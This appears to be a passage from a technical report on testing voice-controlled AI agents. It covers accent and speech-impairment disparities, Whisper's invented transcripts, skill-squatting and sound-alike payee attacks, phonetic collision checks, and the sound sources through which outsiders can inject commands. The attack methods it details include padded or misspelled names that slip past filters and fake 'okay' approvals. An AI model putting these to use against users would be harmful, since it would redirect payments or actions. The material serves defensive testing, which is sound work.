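Recognisers have improved on average, but the gaps between accents have not reliably closed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, with the accent that had the highest average WER. Averaged over the recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 points (Irish English against standard southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English). The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent releases.

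Newer models were sometimes much worse for particular speakers. On one set of simple sentences, WER for people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from a version of Whisper to Meta's MMS, the next release in the sequence. MMS is a separate product built to cover more than a thousand languages, so Whisper users would have seen this increase only if a developer had replaced Whisper with MMS. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen has an error rate of about 5% on a public leaderboard, but it did 7 to 10 points worse than early versions of Whisper on Cantonese and Nkore accents.

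Metzger and colleagues suggest that the way developers test these models may explain this. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported considered variety of accent at all, while mainstream American English was always included. Developers would notice a loss of accuracy on the standard accent before release, but could easily miss one on another accent. Metzger and colleagues' recordings cover mostly second-language speakers and accents of the British Isles, so they do not show whether the gap between Black and white Americans has narrowed. More recently, *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper, Wav2Vec 2.0 and two Amazon recognisers on home visits by nurses. All four did significantly worse with Black patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking in nursing.

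Agents that take audio directly have the problem too. When Ray and colleagues changed only the callers' accents in their retail tasks, the completion rate fell by 1 percentage point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, and the team calls the result indicative. Another reason for caution is that xAI's agent completed 30% of tasks with the accents alone but 39% when noise and interruptions were added, which is hard to explain except as chance or some quirk of the simulation.

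A speaker's accent can also change how an audio language model answers. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to rank such models by how much their open-ended answers varied with accent. The ranking largely held on a second collection with other accents and sentences (a rank correlation of 0.76), which suggests that the differences between models don't depend on one set of recordings. Answers varied most when the models gave advice. The experiment scored answers, not tool calls, but the results are a reason to compare agents' actions between groups of speakers even when the transcripts look equally good.

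Other differences are less regular. *AfriBED* (2026) found that recognisers for Bemba and Nyanja, two languages of Zambia, did worse with non-native speakers in both languages, but error rates were higher for women in Bemba and for men in Nyanja. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) summarises research in which gender gaps also reverse from one system to another. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested models that write sounds instead of words and found only small differences by age, with the fewest errors for speakers aged 42 to 54. By contrast, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that recognition was consistently worse for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, than for a control group. A tester can therefore guess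 which groups are at risk but has to confirm it by measuring the chosen product.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

A decoder that generates text piece by piece can continue with plausible words when the audio contains little information about what was said. Researchers call this a hallucination. Unlike a misheard word, a hallucinated one may not resemble any sound in the recording.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, sent 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia and some without, to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. To find invented text, the researchers looked for segments where the two runs gave different text and more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. In one segment, a person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right but added an instruction about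 softened butter in the first run and one about egg wash in the second.

They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 invented transcripts from the two runs, 38% contained something they judged harmful, such as violence, made-up names and relationships, or a false invitation to visit a website. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was identical in both runs. Inventions affected 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, since silence and background noise took up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia, against 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also included aphasia, age and other traits, a larger share of non-vocal time was associated with more inventions.

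When the team retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. About two thirds of the segments had failed in both earlier runs, so chance alone can't explain the drop, and OpenAI had updated Whisper in November. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they looked for inventions from these services on the segments where Whisper had failed, which is weak evidence about where another recogniser might fail.

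Newer tests contradict that conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, played noise without speech to several recognisers. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the files and FunASR for 29%. Some models may also inherit the fault because developers train them on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

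Published hallucination rates for audio without speech vary too much to predict how a product will behave in a particular kitchen. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such inputs, while *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9%. The choice and length of the clips probably account for much of the difference. WER is undefined for these clips because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

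Several repairs work, at least on their designers' own test clips. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the values inside Whisper's encoder while it ran, which reduced the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* reduced its own rate to 4.5%. That is still one noise clip in 22, and an agent that listens all day in a busy room will receive many such clips. A simpler measure is to run a voice activity detector first, which checks whether a sound contains speech, and pass on only the sounds that do. The detector may wrongly discard quiet or slurred speech, so it needs testing on the same people as the recogniser.

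### Whether an attacker could use these errors

Errors that recur for one group of speakers are predictable, and an attacker could try to exploit them. A high error rate is not enough, because the attacker also has to know which wrong words will appear, and those words have to lead to an action the attacker wants.

For pronunciation, the first condition looks realistic. Scott and colleagues examined 200 errors that they had linked to a speaker's pronunciation, and in about 85% of them the recording contained the expected feature. Anyone who knows that a group says "pen" like "pin" can guess the direction of the mistake without access to the recogniser, and could choose a contact name to match. That attack belongs with the testing of names. However, nobody in these studies tried to exploit an accent error, and a feature that often accompanies mistakes doesn't produce the same mistake every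 time.

Invented text is harder to judge. When transcribing interviews, Whisper usually invented something different on each run, so an outsider could predict where it would fail but not what it would write. Its output is more repetitive when the audio is pure noise. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most frequent inventions into a list, called a "Bag of Hallucinations", so that software can filter them out. An attacker could use the same list, but most of the phrases, such as thanking viewers for watching, are harmless to an agent because they don't call a tool.

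Acknowledgements such as "okay" are the exception, because Whisper large-v3 commonly writes them over non-speech and an agent can take them as answers. Many payment agents use read-back, repeating what they understood and waiting for approval. If the agent asks "Shall I pay Ann Lee fifty dollars?" and the recogniser turns the hum of a fridge into "okay", the agent takes that as approval, and read-back fails to catch any mistake in the payment. This is an inference from what Whisper writes, and none of these experiments tested it with an agent, though it would be easy to test. Filtering out every "okay" would be an awkward remedy, because it would delete the real ones too.

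### Choosing speakers and recordings

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) recommends starting with the people who will use the agent when choosing test recordings. A bank's callers and a warehouse's night shift will need different samples. The tester should also include groups, even small ones, for whom recognition is known to fail: people with regional or second-language accents, speakers of dialects such as African American English, older people, and people with speech impairments. *Speech AI for All*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, lists stuttering, aphasia, dysarthria (unclear speech caused by poor muscle control) and the speech of deaf people as needing separate measurements.

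Every speaker should record some of the same requests, each with a known correct tool call, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. Koenecke and colleagues had to search their interviews for matching phrases, but a tester can write them in advance. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used recordings of this kind in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, in which 101 older adults read 30 commands for Amazon's Alexa.

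Speech read aloud is easier to recognise, though. Metzger and colleagues found that some of the latest recognisers had a gap between accents of 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech. Reading also removes dialect grammar, since nobody will read "he's a pastor" as "he a pastor". So each person should also make requests in their own words. The tester can describe a situation ("you owe Ann Lee fifteen dollars for lunch") and let the speaker decide how to ask.

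Synthetic accents are useful for a first test because a tester can change the accent and keep everything else the same. If an agent fails with them, it is worth recruiting real speakers at once. A pass is weak evidence, both because of the general limits of synthetic speech and because a synthesiser's version of an accent may leave out the features that cause errors. Laskar and colleagues varied the synthesiser, the gender of the voice and the background noise but not the accent, so the small losses they found when moving from text to speech don't show how accents affect performance.

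The test set should also include recordings with no request in them. The 1,810 speechless clips in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, which include room tone, music and other labelled sounds, are a reasonable model. An agent test should add coughs, long pauses in the middle of a request, and silence after each question the agent asks, especially a request for approval. The correct result is no tool call. The tester reports the share of clips that produced any text and, separately, the share that produced a call. If 300 clips produce no calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the 95% upper limit after n trials with no calls is roughly 3/n.

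### Reporting each group

The following constructed example shows a voice agent that passes a target of 5% on both WER and action error rate.

| Group | Requests | WER | Wrong actions | Action error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common local accent | 800 | 4% | 24 | 3% |
| Second-language accents | 150 | 7% | 12 | 8% |
| Speech impairment | 50 | 15% | 14 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 5% |

The average is accurate but misleading. More than a quarter of requests from people with a speech impairment end in the wrong action, but this group makes up only a twentieth of the sample, so it barely affects the total. Their WER of 15% looks bad but not disastrous and doesn't show how often the wrong action follows, so each group needs a score for actions as well as words. A report should give the worst group's result next to the average, and a release decision should depend on both.

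Fifty requests are too few to estimate the worst rate precisely. If each request were independent, 14 failures in 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 42%. Requests from one person are not independent, so if only five people made all fifty, the uncertainty is larger and one unusual voice could determine the result. Adding speakers reduces the uncertainty more than adding requests from each speaker. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* averages each speaker's errors first and gives a 95% interval for every group, which is a good format to copy.

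When a test compares many groups of speakers, one will look worst by chance. The tester can guard against this by using half of the speakers to identify the worst group, then measuring that group again among the other half and publishing the second result.

The whole test has to run again whenever the recogniser or the speech model changes, since an update that improves average accuracy may worsen recognition of one accent. Testing should also continue after release. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue for auditing medical note-taking software the way regulators monitor drugs after approval, and the same reasoning applies to agents that move money.

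### Who has to repeat themselves

Suppose the developer of the agent in the table adds a safeguard that asks for confirmation when the recogniser's confidence is low. Assume that it catches 80% of wrong actions and also questions 5% of correct ones, in every group. For a group with an action error rate of e, the share of requests that it interrupts is

0.8e + 0.05(1 − e)

People with the common accent have to repeat or confirm about 7% of their requests, compared with 26% for people with a speech impairment. People with a speech impairment also benefit the most, as their rate of uncaught errors falls from 28% to 5.6%, but that is still more than nine times the 0.6% that remains for people with the common accent.

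A real recogniser can give high confidence scores to wrong transcriptions of an unfamiliar accent. The safeguard then interrupts those speakers less often than the formula suggests and lets more of their errors through. The tester therefore has to measure, for each group, how often the safeguard interrupts and how many errors it lets through.

Voice identity checks can also work less well for the same people. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* reports average accuracy at identifying a speaker of 78% for white speakers, 70% for Latinx, 66% for Black and 61% for Asian speakers, in a test that included Microsoft software from 2021. The test used non-speech sounds and small groups, so the figures don't transfer to a bank's voice login. They are still a reason not to assume that a voice check will make up for poor speech recognition.

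Recognition failures can hurt users as well as waste their time. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African American users and found that these failures did psychological harm and left people feeling that the technology treated them as outsiders. Some users will give up. *Speech AI for All* proposes that audits count retries and abandoned attempts. An agent's logs should record both, because when a caller hangs up after being asked to repeat themselves three times, no wrong payment is made and the call can easily be mistaken for a success.

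## Checking for names that sound alike

Some recognition errors recur so regularly that an attacker can exploit them without playing any audio to the victim. The attacker registers a service under a name that the recogniser confuses with that of a trusted service. When a user asks for the trusted service, the assistant opens the attacker's instead, even though the user spoke clearly and correctly.

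Researchers developed this attack on the smart speakers of the late 2010s, mainly those running Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Both assistants let outside developers publish voice apps, which Amazon called skills. When a user said "Alexa, ask Capital One for my balance", Amazon's servers transcribed the sentence, looked up the skill's name, and passed the request to the developer's server. From 2017, Alexa no longer required users to enable a skill first, so saying a name was enough to start an outside developer's software.

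The simplest version of this attack uses homophones. A skill called "Capital Won" sounds exactly like "Capital One", so nothing in the audio distinguishes them. Once a user opens it, the impostor skill can ask for account details in the same synthetic voice as any other skill.

### Errors regular enough to exploit

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured how predictable Alexa's mistakes were. They submitted recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words, each recording 50 times because Alexa did not always transcribe it the same way. Alexa got 68.9% of the transcripts right. It misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, and for each of these a single wrong word made up more than half of the errors. In eight cases the two words were homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". In ten others the wrong word differed by one speech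 sound, as "call" does from "coal".

The team then tested whether errors found with one set of voices would work on another. They identified 27 regular errors from half of the speakers and registered a pair of skills for each in Alexa's developer mode. They played recordings of the other 30 people asking for one skill and counted how often the other skill opened. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, and more than half the time for 18. Every request for "Coal" opened "Call". In one of the two pairs where the wrong skill never opened, Alexa took "Louder" as its own volume command.

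These rates apply to words the team chose because Alexa misheard them, so they don't estimate the share of skills at risk. Only 31 skill names in Amazon's store contained one of the 24 words. A one-word name gives a recogniser little context, so longer names may be safer.

An attacker can also target errors specific to how a group of people speaks. Kumar and colleagues call this spear skill squatting, after spear phishing. They looked for errors that occurred regularly in only one of six American dialect regions, or only for men or women. A skill called "Feed" captured 59.0% of the requests for "Fade" from Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% across all speakers. "Pen" captured 26.3% of the requests for "Pin" from the Midland region, compared with 10.0% overall. The difference was statistically significant for 8 of 11 regional pairs and 10 of 12 gender pairs. Each region had only ten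 speakers, so the experiment is better evidence that such targeting is possible than of how well it works.

### Names that absorb the rest of the sentence

Some attacks need no recognition error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) reports that Alexa and Google Assistant both picked the skill whose name matched the longest stretch of the request. "Open Capital One please" would therefore start a skill called "Capital One Please" if somebody had registered one. In a survey of 156 owners, 64% of those with an Amazon Echo and 55% of those with a Google Home said they would use the phrase "open Sleep Sounds please". About 28% said they had opened a skill they did not want.

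The team picked ten skills from each store and built competing skills with an extra word in the name. On Alexa, adding "please", "the" or "app" let the competing skill take the matching request for all ten skills, and adding "my" did so for seven. On Google Assistant, only "app" worked, because the system filtered out names with suspicious words. Respelling "please" as "plese" and "my" as "mai" got past the filter for all ten.

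Zhang, Mi and colleagues used the recogniser's own errors to choose names that sound similar to those of existing skills. They played the names of 100 skills from each store to the assistants, noted which were transcribed wrongly every time, and gave their own test skills the wrongly transcribed names. With synthetic voices, the test skills opened instead of the requested ones in 108 of 170 attempts on Alexa and 30 of 55 on Google Assistant. For example, a request for "Florida snake quiz" opened "Florida state quiz". The assistants made more errors with five human speakers than with synthetic voices. On average, Alexa consistently misrecognised 31 of the 100 names they read, and Google Assistant 6.

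The team also published harmless skills in Amazon's real store. This was the only one of these experiments to reach unsuspecting customers. One skill was called "sleep sounds please", after a popular skill called "sleep sounds", and a control had a name that nobody would say by accident. In three weeks, 325 people opened "sleep sounds please" and 200 opened the control. Its users made about twice as many requests that the skill did not recognise as the control's users did (1.11 per user, against 0.56), and they quit immediately about ten times as often (0.61 times per user, against 0.06). Across the imitation skills, more than a fifth of the unrecognised requests were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. Some people had clearly opened the wrong skill, though it isn't possible to tell from the figures how many.

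### Slips of the tongue and loose matching

Users misspeak too, and an attacker can register a skill under a name they are likely to say by mistake. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Life after Speech Recognition*, give the example of a "Truth Bank" skill that targets customers of "True Bank". They cite an estimate that most people make between 7 and 22 slips of the tongue a day.

The paper is mainly about what happens after transcription. A voice app offers several actions, called intents, such as checking a balance or sending money. The developer supplies sample phrases for each, and the platform matches a new request to the closest one. This matching tolerates small differences, so "open True Banks" still works, but it can also send a request to the wrong action within a legitimate service. For example, a bank's app might list "pay my card" for one action and "block my card" for another.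 "Stop my card payment" resembles both, so the app could make the payment the customer wanted to prevent, even if every word was transcribed correctly. Names within a request can also be matched loosely. In one of the paper's examples, the app fills in the recipient of a transfer from a built-in list of common American first names, which might lead it to mistake an unusual name for a common one.

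Zhang, Xu and colleagues built LipFuzzer, a tool to find such weak points. It uses a statistical model of the slips people are likely to make to alter the pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar of an app's published commands. A synthetic voice then speaks the altered commands to the assistant. An app counts as vulnerable if a plausible slip takes the user somewhere unintended, whether or not an attacker is waiting there. The tool flagged 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills and 2,295 of 2,328 Google apps. When the team checked samples of the flagged apps, about 71% of the Alexa skills and 29% of the Google apps were vulnerable. If those samples were representative, about 58% of all Alexa skills and 29% of all Google apps would be vulnerable. *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages* extends the method to Chinese, whose speech errors follow other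 patterns.

### What turned up in the stores

In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) looked for squatting among 90,194 skills from seven national Alexa stores. They found 85 pairs of names similar enough to be possible squatting but no systematic malicious use, and some developers had registered variants of their own names. They suggest that Amazon may have acted on the earlier findings. The reward may also have been too small, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues noted that voice apps at the time mostly did nothing critical. If so, the lack of systematic abuse is less reassuring for an agent that can make payments.

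An attacker on Alexa could give a skill exactly the same name as an existing one. In the American store, 9,948 skills shared their exact name with at least one other, and Lentzsch and colleagues could not fully determine how Alexa chose between them. Alexa usually chose skills with more ratings. But when the team published two test skills with the same name, Alexa opened the newer one, which asked users for more information, and kept doing so after 12 volunteers had rated the older one.

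When two skill names differed only in spelling, spacing or punctuation, Alexa opened the same skill whichever one was requested in 28 of 36 pairs, and neither skill in the other eight. It usually preferred the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts", which hinders an attacker if only nonstandard spellings are still available. Threatpost (2021) reported that Amazon rejected the study's security claims.

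Amazon's rules prohibited skill names that sounded too much like existing ones, but enforcement was weak. Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (*SkillFence*, 2022) submitted a skill called "phit bit", and Amazon approved it after several attempts. On one attempt, the reviewers said the skill did not work, because their spoken request had opened the real Fitbit skill instead. The team never released it.

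All of these figures describe products from 2018 to 2022 and should not be quoted as properties of a 2026 assistant. A tester of a current platform needs to find out whether outsiders can still publish services that users open by name, whether a service can run before the user has installed it, whether two services can share a name, and how the platform chooses when a request fits both.

### Using the customer's other accounts as evidence

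Hooda and colleagues designed SkillFence, a browser extension that does not depend on the store to protect customers. It is based on the observation that people usually visit a company's website or install its phone app before they use its skill. SkillFence checks which sites and Android apps the customer uses, and finds the skill that each company links to from its own website. It then enables that skill and disables others that sound like it. An attacker can copy Fitbit's description and privacy-policy address, but can't place a link on Fitbit's site without breaking into it.

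For pairs of skills with similar names, Alexa opened the wrong one in 30 of 106 trials with synthetic speech and 13 of 48 with speech assembled from human recordings. After the team enabled the intended skill and disabled the other, Alexa never opened the wrong one in either set.

The complete system did less well because it first had to infer which skills the customer wanted. Using browsing and app data from 116 people, it reduced the number of times the wrong skill opened from 23 to 6 and raised correct openings from 194 to 251. It wrongly disabled 9.17% of the skills people used and left enabled 19.83% of the skills that could be confused with them. An automatic version would probably have done worse, because only 474 of the 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account had the necessary link, and the researchers added entries by hand for 72 of the 162 skills their participants used. Setup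 also took about an hour per customer because Alexa allowed only one change at a time.

### Working a collision check

Kumar and colleagues recommended that stores compare the pronunciation of every new name with those of names already registered. The same check works on any list from which an agent selects by spoken name. It converts each name to phonemes (the separate sounds of a language), counts how many phonemes have to change to turn one name into the other, and flags the pairs with a small count.

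A common notation for the first step is ARPABET, which writes the sounds of American English in capital letters. The CMU dictionary gives the ARPABET spelling of about 134,000 words. Ignoring stress, some of the names in this report come out as follows:

```
Capital One    K AE P AH T AH L  W AH N
Capital Won    K AE P AH T AH L  W AH N    distance 0
Captain One    K AE P T AH N  W AH N       distance 2

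fifteen        F IH F T IY N
fifty          F IH F T IY                 distance 1
```

The number on the right is the edit distance, the smallest number of phonemes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced. "Captain One" is at distance 2 from "Capital One" because one AH disappears and an L becomes an N. For long names a program fills in a table, in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i phonemes of one name and the first j of the other:

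D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two current phonemes are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last entry is the answer.

Counting every change as 1 is crude, because swapping two similar vowels alters a word less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. Zhang, Mi and colleagues therefore estimated a cost for each swap from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in the dictionary:

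cost(α, β) = 1 − [S(α, β) + S(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

S counts how often one phoneme replaces the other between accepted pronunciations of the same word, and F counts how often each phoneme occurs. As an invented example, if two vowels occur 600 and 400 times and replace each other 200 times in total, swapping them has a weight of 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8. Hooda and colleagues used almost the same formula but also divided by the length of the names. Dividing by length matters for short names because each phoneme is a larger share of the sound. "Ann" and "Dan" differ by one phoneme, as do "fifteen" and "fifty", but that phoneme makes up more of the shorter pair.

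Zhang, Mi and colleagues checked 19,670 Alexa skills and found 531 whose names were pronounced the same as another skill's but spelled differently. Including names within a pronunciation distance of 1 raised the number to 2,630.

### What the check misses

A small distance does not reliably predict which mistakes an assistant will make. For six of Kumar and colleagues' pairs, the table compares the plain edit distance with how often the rival skill opened.

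| Skill requested | Rival | Edit distance | Rival opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Cell | 0 | 100% |
| Main | Maine | 0 | 3.1% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0 | 0% |
| Coal | Call | 1 | 100% |
| Bean | Been | 1 | 17.8% |
| Mill | No | 3 | 84.6% |

"Mill" and "No" share no phonemes, and the researchers could hear no reason for the confusion, but the "No" skill received most of the requests for "Mill". "Boil" and "Boyle" sound identical, and Alexa had nearly always written "Boyle" when transcribing single words, but the "Boyle" skill never opened. A distance of 0 means only that two names can't be told apart by sound. Which skill opens depends on the spelling the recogniser usually produces and on the platform's matching rules, and either can change with an update.

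The threshold is also hard to set. The misheard names that Zhang, Mi and colleagues turned into attacks had a phonetic distance of 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human ones. Their scanner's limit was 1, so it would miss many of these confusions. A high limit can flag too many names. Hooda and colleagues never saw the wrong skill open when two names were more than 400 apart on their own scale, but just under 5% of all pairs of skills were closer than that. In their collection of 51,964 skills, that is up to about 2,600 neighbours for the average skill.

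Two names can be confused even when their phonemes differ considerably. "Capital One Please" is four phonemes longer than "Capital One", so the check needs a separate rule for names that contain another name plus ordinary words of a request. Zhang, Mi and colleagues compiled 11 such prefixes and 6 suffixes from their survey. Their scan also found a skill called "me a dog fact", a name that makes sense only as a way to intercept the request "tell me a dog fact". Of the 9,120 different words in Alexa skill names, 1,564 were missing from the pronunciation dictionary, so a program had to guess how they sound. A dictionary also records one standard accent, in which "pin" and "pen" differ by a phoneme, but many speakers pronounce them the same.

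A list of the errors that the chosen recogniser actually makes is therefore better than a list predicted from phonemes. Kumar and colleagues used the phoneme confusions in their 188 words to predict mistakes for 12,869 new words, and Alexa made a predicted mistake on 3,606 of them, or 28%. The predictions were useful to an attacker, who needs only one good name, but a defender who relied on them would have put most of the effort into the wrong pairs.

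To find which names an agent confuses, the tester records each name inside a full request, such as "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars", and plays it to the agent several times in several voices, with the same custom vocabulary and noise as in real use. The tester notes which entry the agent selects and keeps any transcript. A list of 300 contacts in five voices with three repeats makes 4,500 clips, or about two and a half hours of audio at two seconds each. Every name needs testing in both directions, because a recogniser that favours common words may mishear "Coal" as "Call" but not "Call" as "Coal". Edit distance misses this difference because it is the same both ways. Wrong transcripts that match no existing entry are also worth keeping, because an attacker would want to register those names and the platform can block them in advance.

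The phoneme check is still useful for names that nobody has recorded yet, such as one that a stranger is trying to register. It can pick out the candidates in milliseconds, and testing them with the recogniser can then show which are dangerous.

### From skills to contacts, payees and files

These experiments all involved voice app stores. They showed that speech recognition can mishear names in consistent ways and that a platform that selects apps by spoken name can open the wrong one. One experiment also showed that this had happened to real customers. None tested an agent choosing a payee, contact or file, so applying the findings to those choices is an inference.

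This attack is plausible wherever an outsider can add an entry to the list and the agent acts on a spoken name without further evidence. If a payment app saves everyone who sends the user a payment request, a stranger can call himself "Ann Leigh" and wait for the user to ask the agent to pay Ann Lee. Using the list of payees as custom vocabulary for the speech recognizer would add to the risk. Shared folders are vulnerable if the agent picks the longest file name that matches the spoken words. When a user asks for "budget final, please", the agent might choose a file an outsider has uploaded as "budget final please" instead of "budget final".

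Tools are probably less exposed to this. Users of current agents usually say what they want done, and the language model picks a tool from written descriptions, so the sound of a tool's name matters only when the user says it. A language model may also handle two similar entries better than longest-match rules did, because it can identify both and ask the user which one they meant, but it may instead pick one without asking.

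A tester can measure how often sound-alike names make the agent choose the wrong payee by adding such names to the payee list. Ten speakers each ask for 20 payees five times, first with a list without sound-alike names and then with one added for every payee, which gives 1,000 requests per list. The increase in wrong selections measures what an attacker would gain by adding these names. The tester should count the agent's clarifying questions separately, because "Do you mean Ann Lee or Ann Leigh?" doesn't help when spoken aloud. The agent would have to show the spelling or mention another detail that differs.

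SkillFence's principle could also help here. An agent that has paid one Ann Lee every month has good reason to choose her over another Ann Lee who first appeared yesterday. But the agent has no such history to use for a first payment, and an attacker who gets one small payment through would start to build one.

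## Finding out which sounds can reach the agent

An attacker who registers a sound-alike name has to wait for the user to say the real one, while an outsider whose audio reaches the agent can supply the whole request. A tester therefore needs to list every sound source that can reach the agent, what an outsider would need to use each one, and whether the agent can tell its sound from the user's voice.

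Wang and colleagues express the problem in two steps. A function G estimates who produced a sound x and whom they were addressing, given the context c. A policy P then decides whether that person may have the requested operation u:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

Here ŝ is the estimated source, d̂ is the estimated addressee, and â is 1 if the agent goes ahead. A security failure occurs when â is 1 but the policy would have refused given the true source and addressee. Strict rules about who may pay bills don't help if G attributes a television presenter's voice to the account holder. A simple agent has no G and treats any speech after the wake word as its user's.

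### An inventory of sound sources

| Source | What an outsider needs | What could distinguish it from a request by the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A confusable name, or a moment when the user is talking to somebody else | Only the wording and the context, since the voice is genuine |
| Bystanders | To be within earshot, perhaps through an open window | A voice check that covers the whole request |
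| Television and radio | Airtime, or a presenter who happens to quote a command | A voice check, or a stored copy of a known advertisement |
| The device's own loudspeaker | Something that the device will play, such as a radio stream | The device's copy of what it is playing |
| Remote meeting participants | An invitation to the call | A separate audio stream for each participant |
| Uploaded or fetched media | A voicemail, video or other file that the agent will open | The software's record that the sound came from a file |
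| Signals people cannot hear | A special loudspeaker nearby, an ordinary one that plays the attacker's audio, or a laser with a clear view | Traces that the injection leaves in the recording |

The last column lists what a developer could use, but products often do not use it. For bystanders, for example, *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that smart speakers accepted commands from any voice by default. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let them unlock doors. Phones and tablets checked for the owner's voice, but only on the wake word. If the owner's voice said "Hey Siri" and a different voice said the rest, the phone carried out the command. The team also trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice, and for each one found an off-the-shelf synthetic voice that passed the check. A tester can check whether a device verifies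 only the wake word in a minute, by saying the wake word in the enrolled voice and having a colleague say the command.

When audio comes from a meeting or a file, the agent's software starts with information about its source. Conference software may deliver each participant's audio separately, and a program that opens a voicemail can identify it as one. The agent loses this information if a developer mixes the streams or passes the file to the model as though it were the user's speech. Instructions hidden in such media need their own tests, but at this stage the tester should already note whether a label for the source reaches the model.

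Agents that listen continuously are more exposed because background speech can enter a conversation already under way. Wang and colleagues describe two benchmarks for this problem. SH-Bench tests whether an audio language model can attend to the intended speaker and protect what bystanders say. VoxPrivacy tests what information a model discloses and to whom, and its results include failures. Neither covers tool calls in much depth, so the tester has to add them. The tester could choose a harmless request with an unmistakable result, such as adding a blue lamp to a shopping list, and deliver it through every source in the table. The log should show whether the agent woke, what it transcribed, which tool it called and to whom it attributed the request.

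### Waking by accident

A wake word keeps most background sound from reaching the agent, but the device can make errors in detecting it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, mention that Siri started several times when people nearby said "Are you serious?" or "a series of". This anecdote doesn't give a rate, but a tester can estimate one by playing recorded television and conversation to the device for T hours and counting the activations. If there are none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/T per hour. A hundred hours without an activation would therefore still allow a rate of 0.03 per hour, or about one every eight days in a home where the television is on for four hours a day.

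Broadcasts can also contain the real wake word. In a 2014 advertisement, an actor gave a voice command to an Xbox, and the command also operated consoles in viewers' homes. In January 2017, a television presenter quoted a child who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa, and the quotation set off viewers' Echo speakers.

Three months later, Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor said the wake phrase and asked what a Whopper was. Speakers in viewers' homes began to read out the Wikipedia entry, which pranksters soon edited. Within hours Google had stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, although they still answered a person who asked the same question. Burger King then broadcast new versions that woke the speakers again, so blocking a known recording evidently does not protect against new ones.

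The best-known accident involved no broadcast. In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, who phoned to warn them. Amazon explained the event to reporters as a chain of recognition errors:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the speaker woke.
2. It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
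3. It asked aloud who should receive the message, and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more of the conversation as "right".

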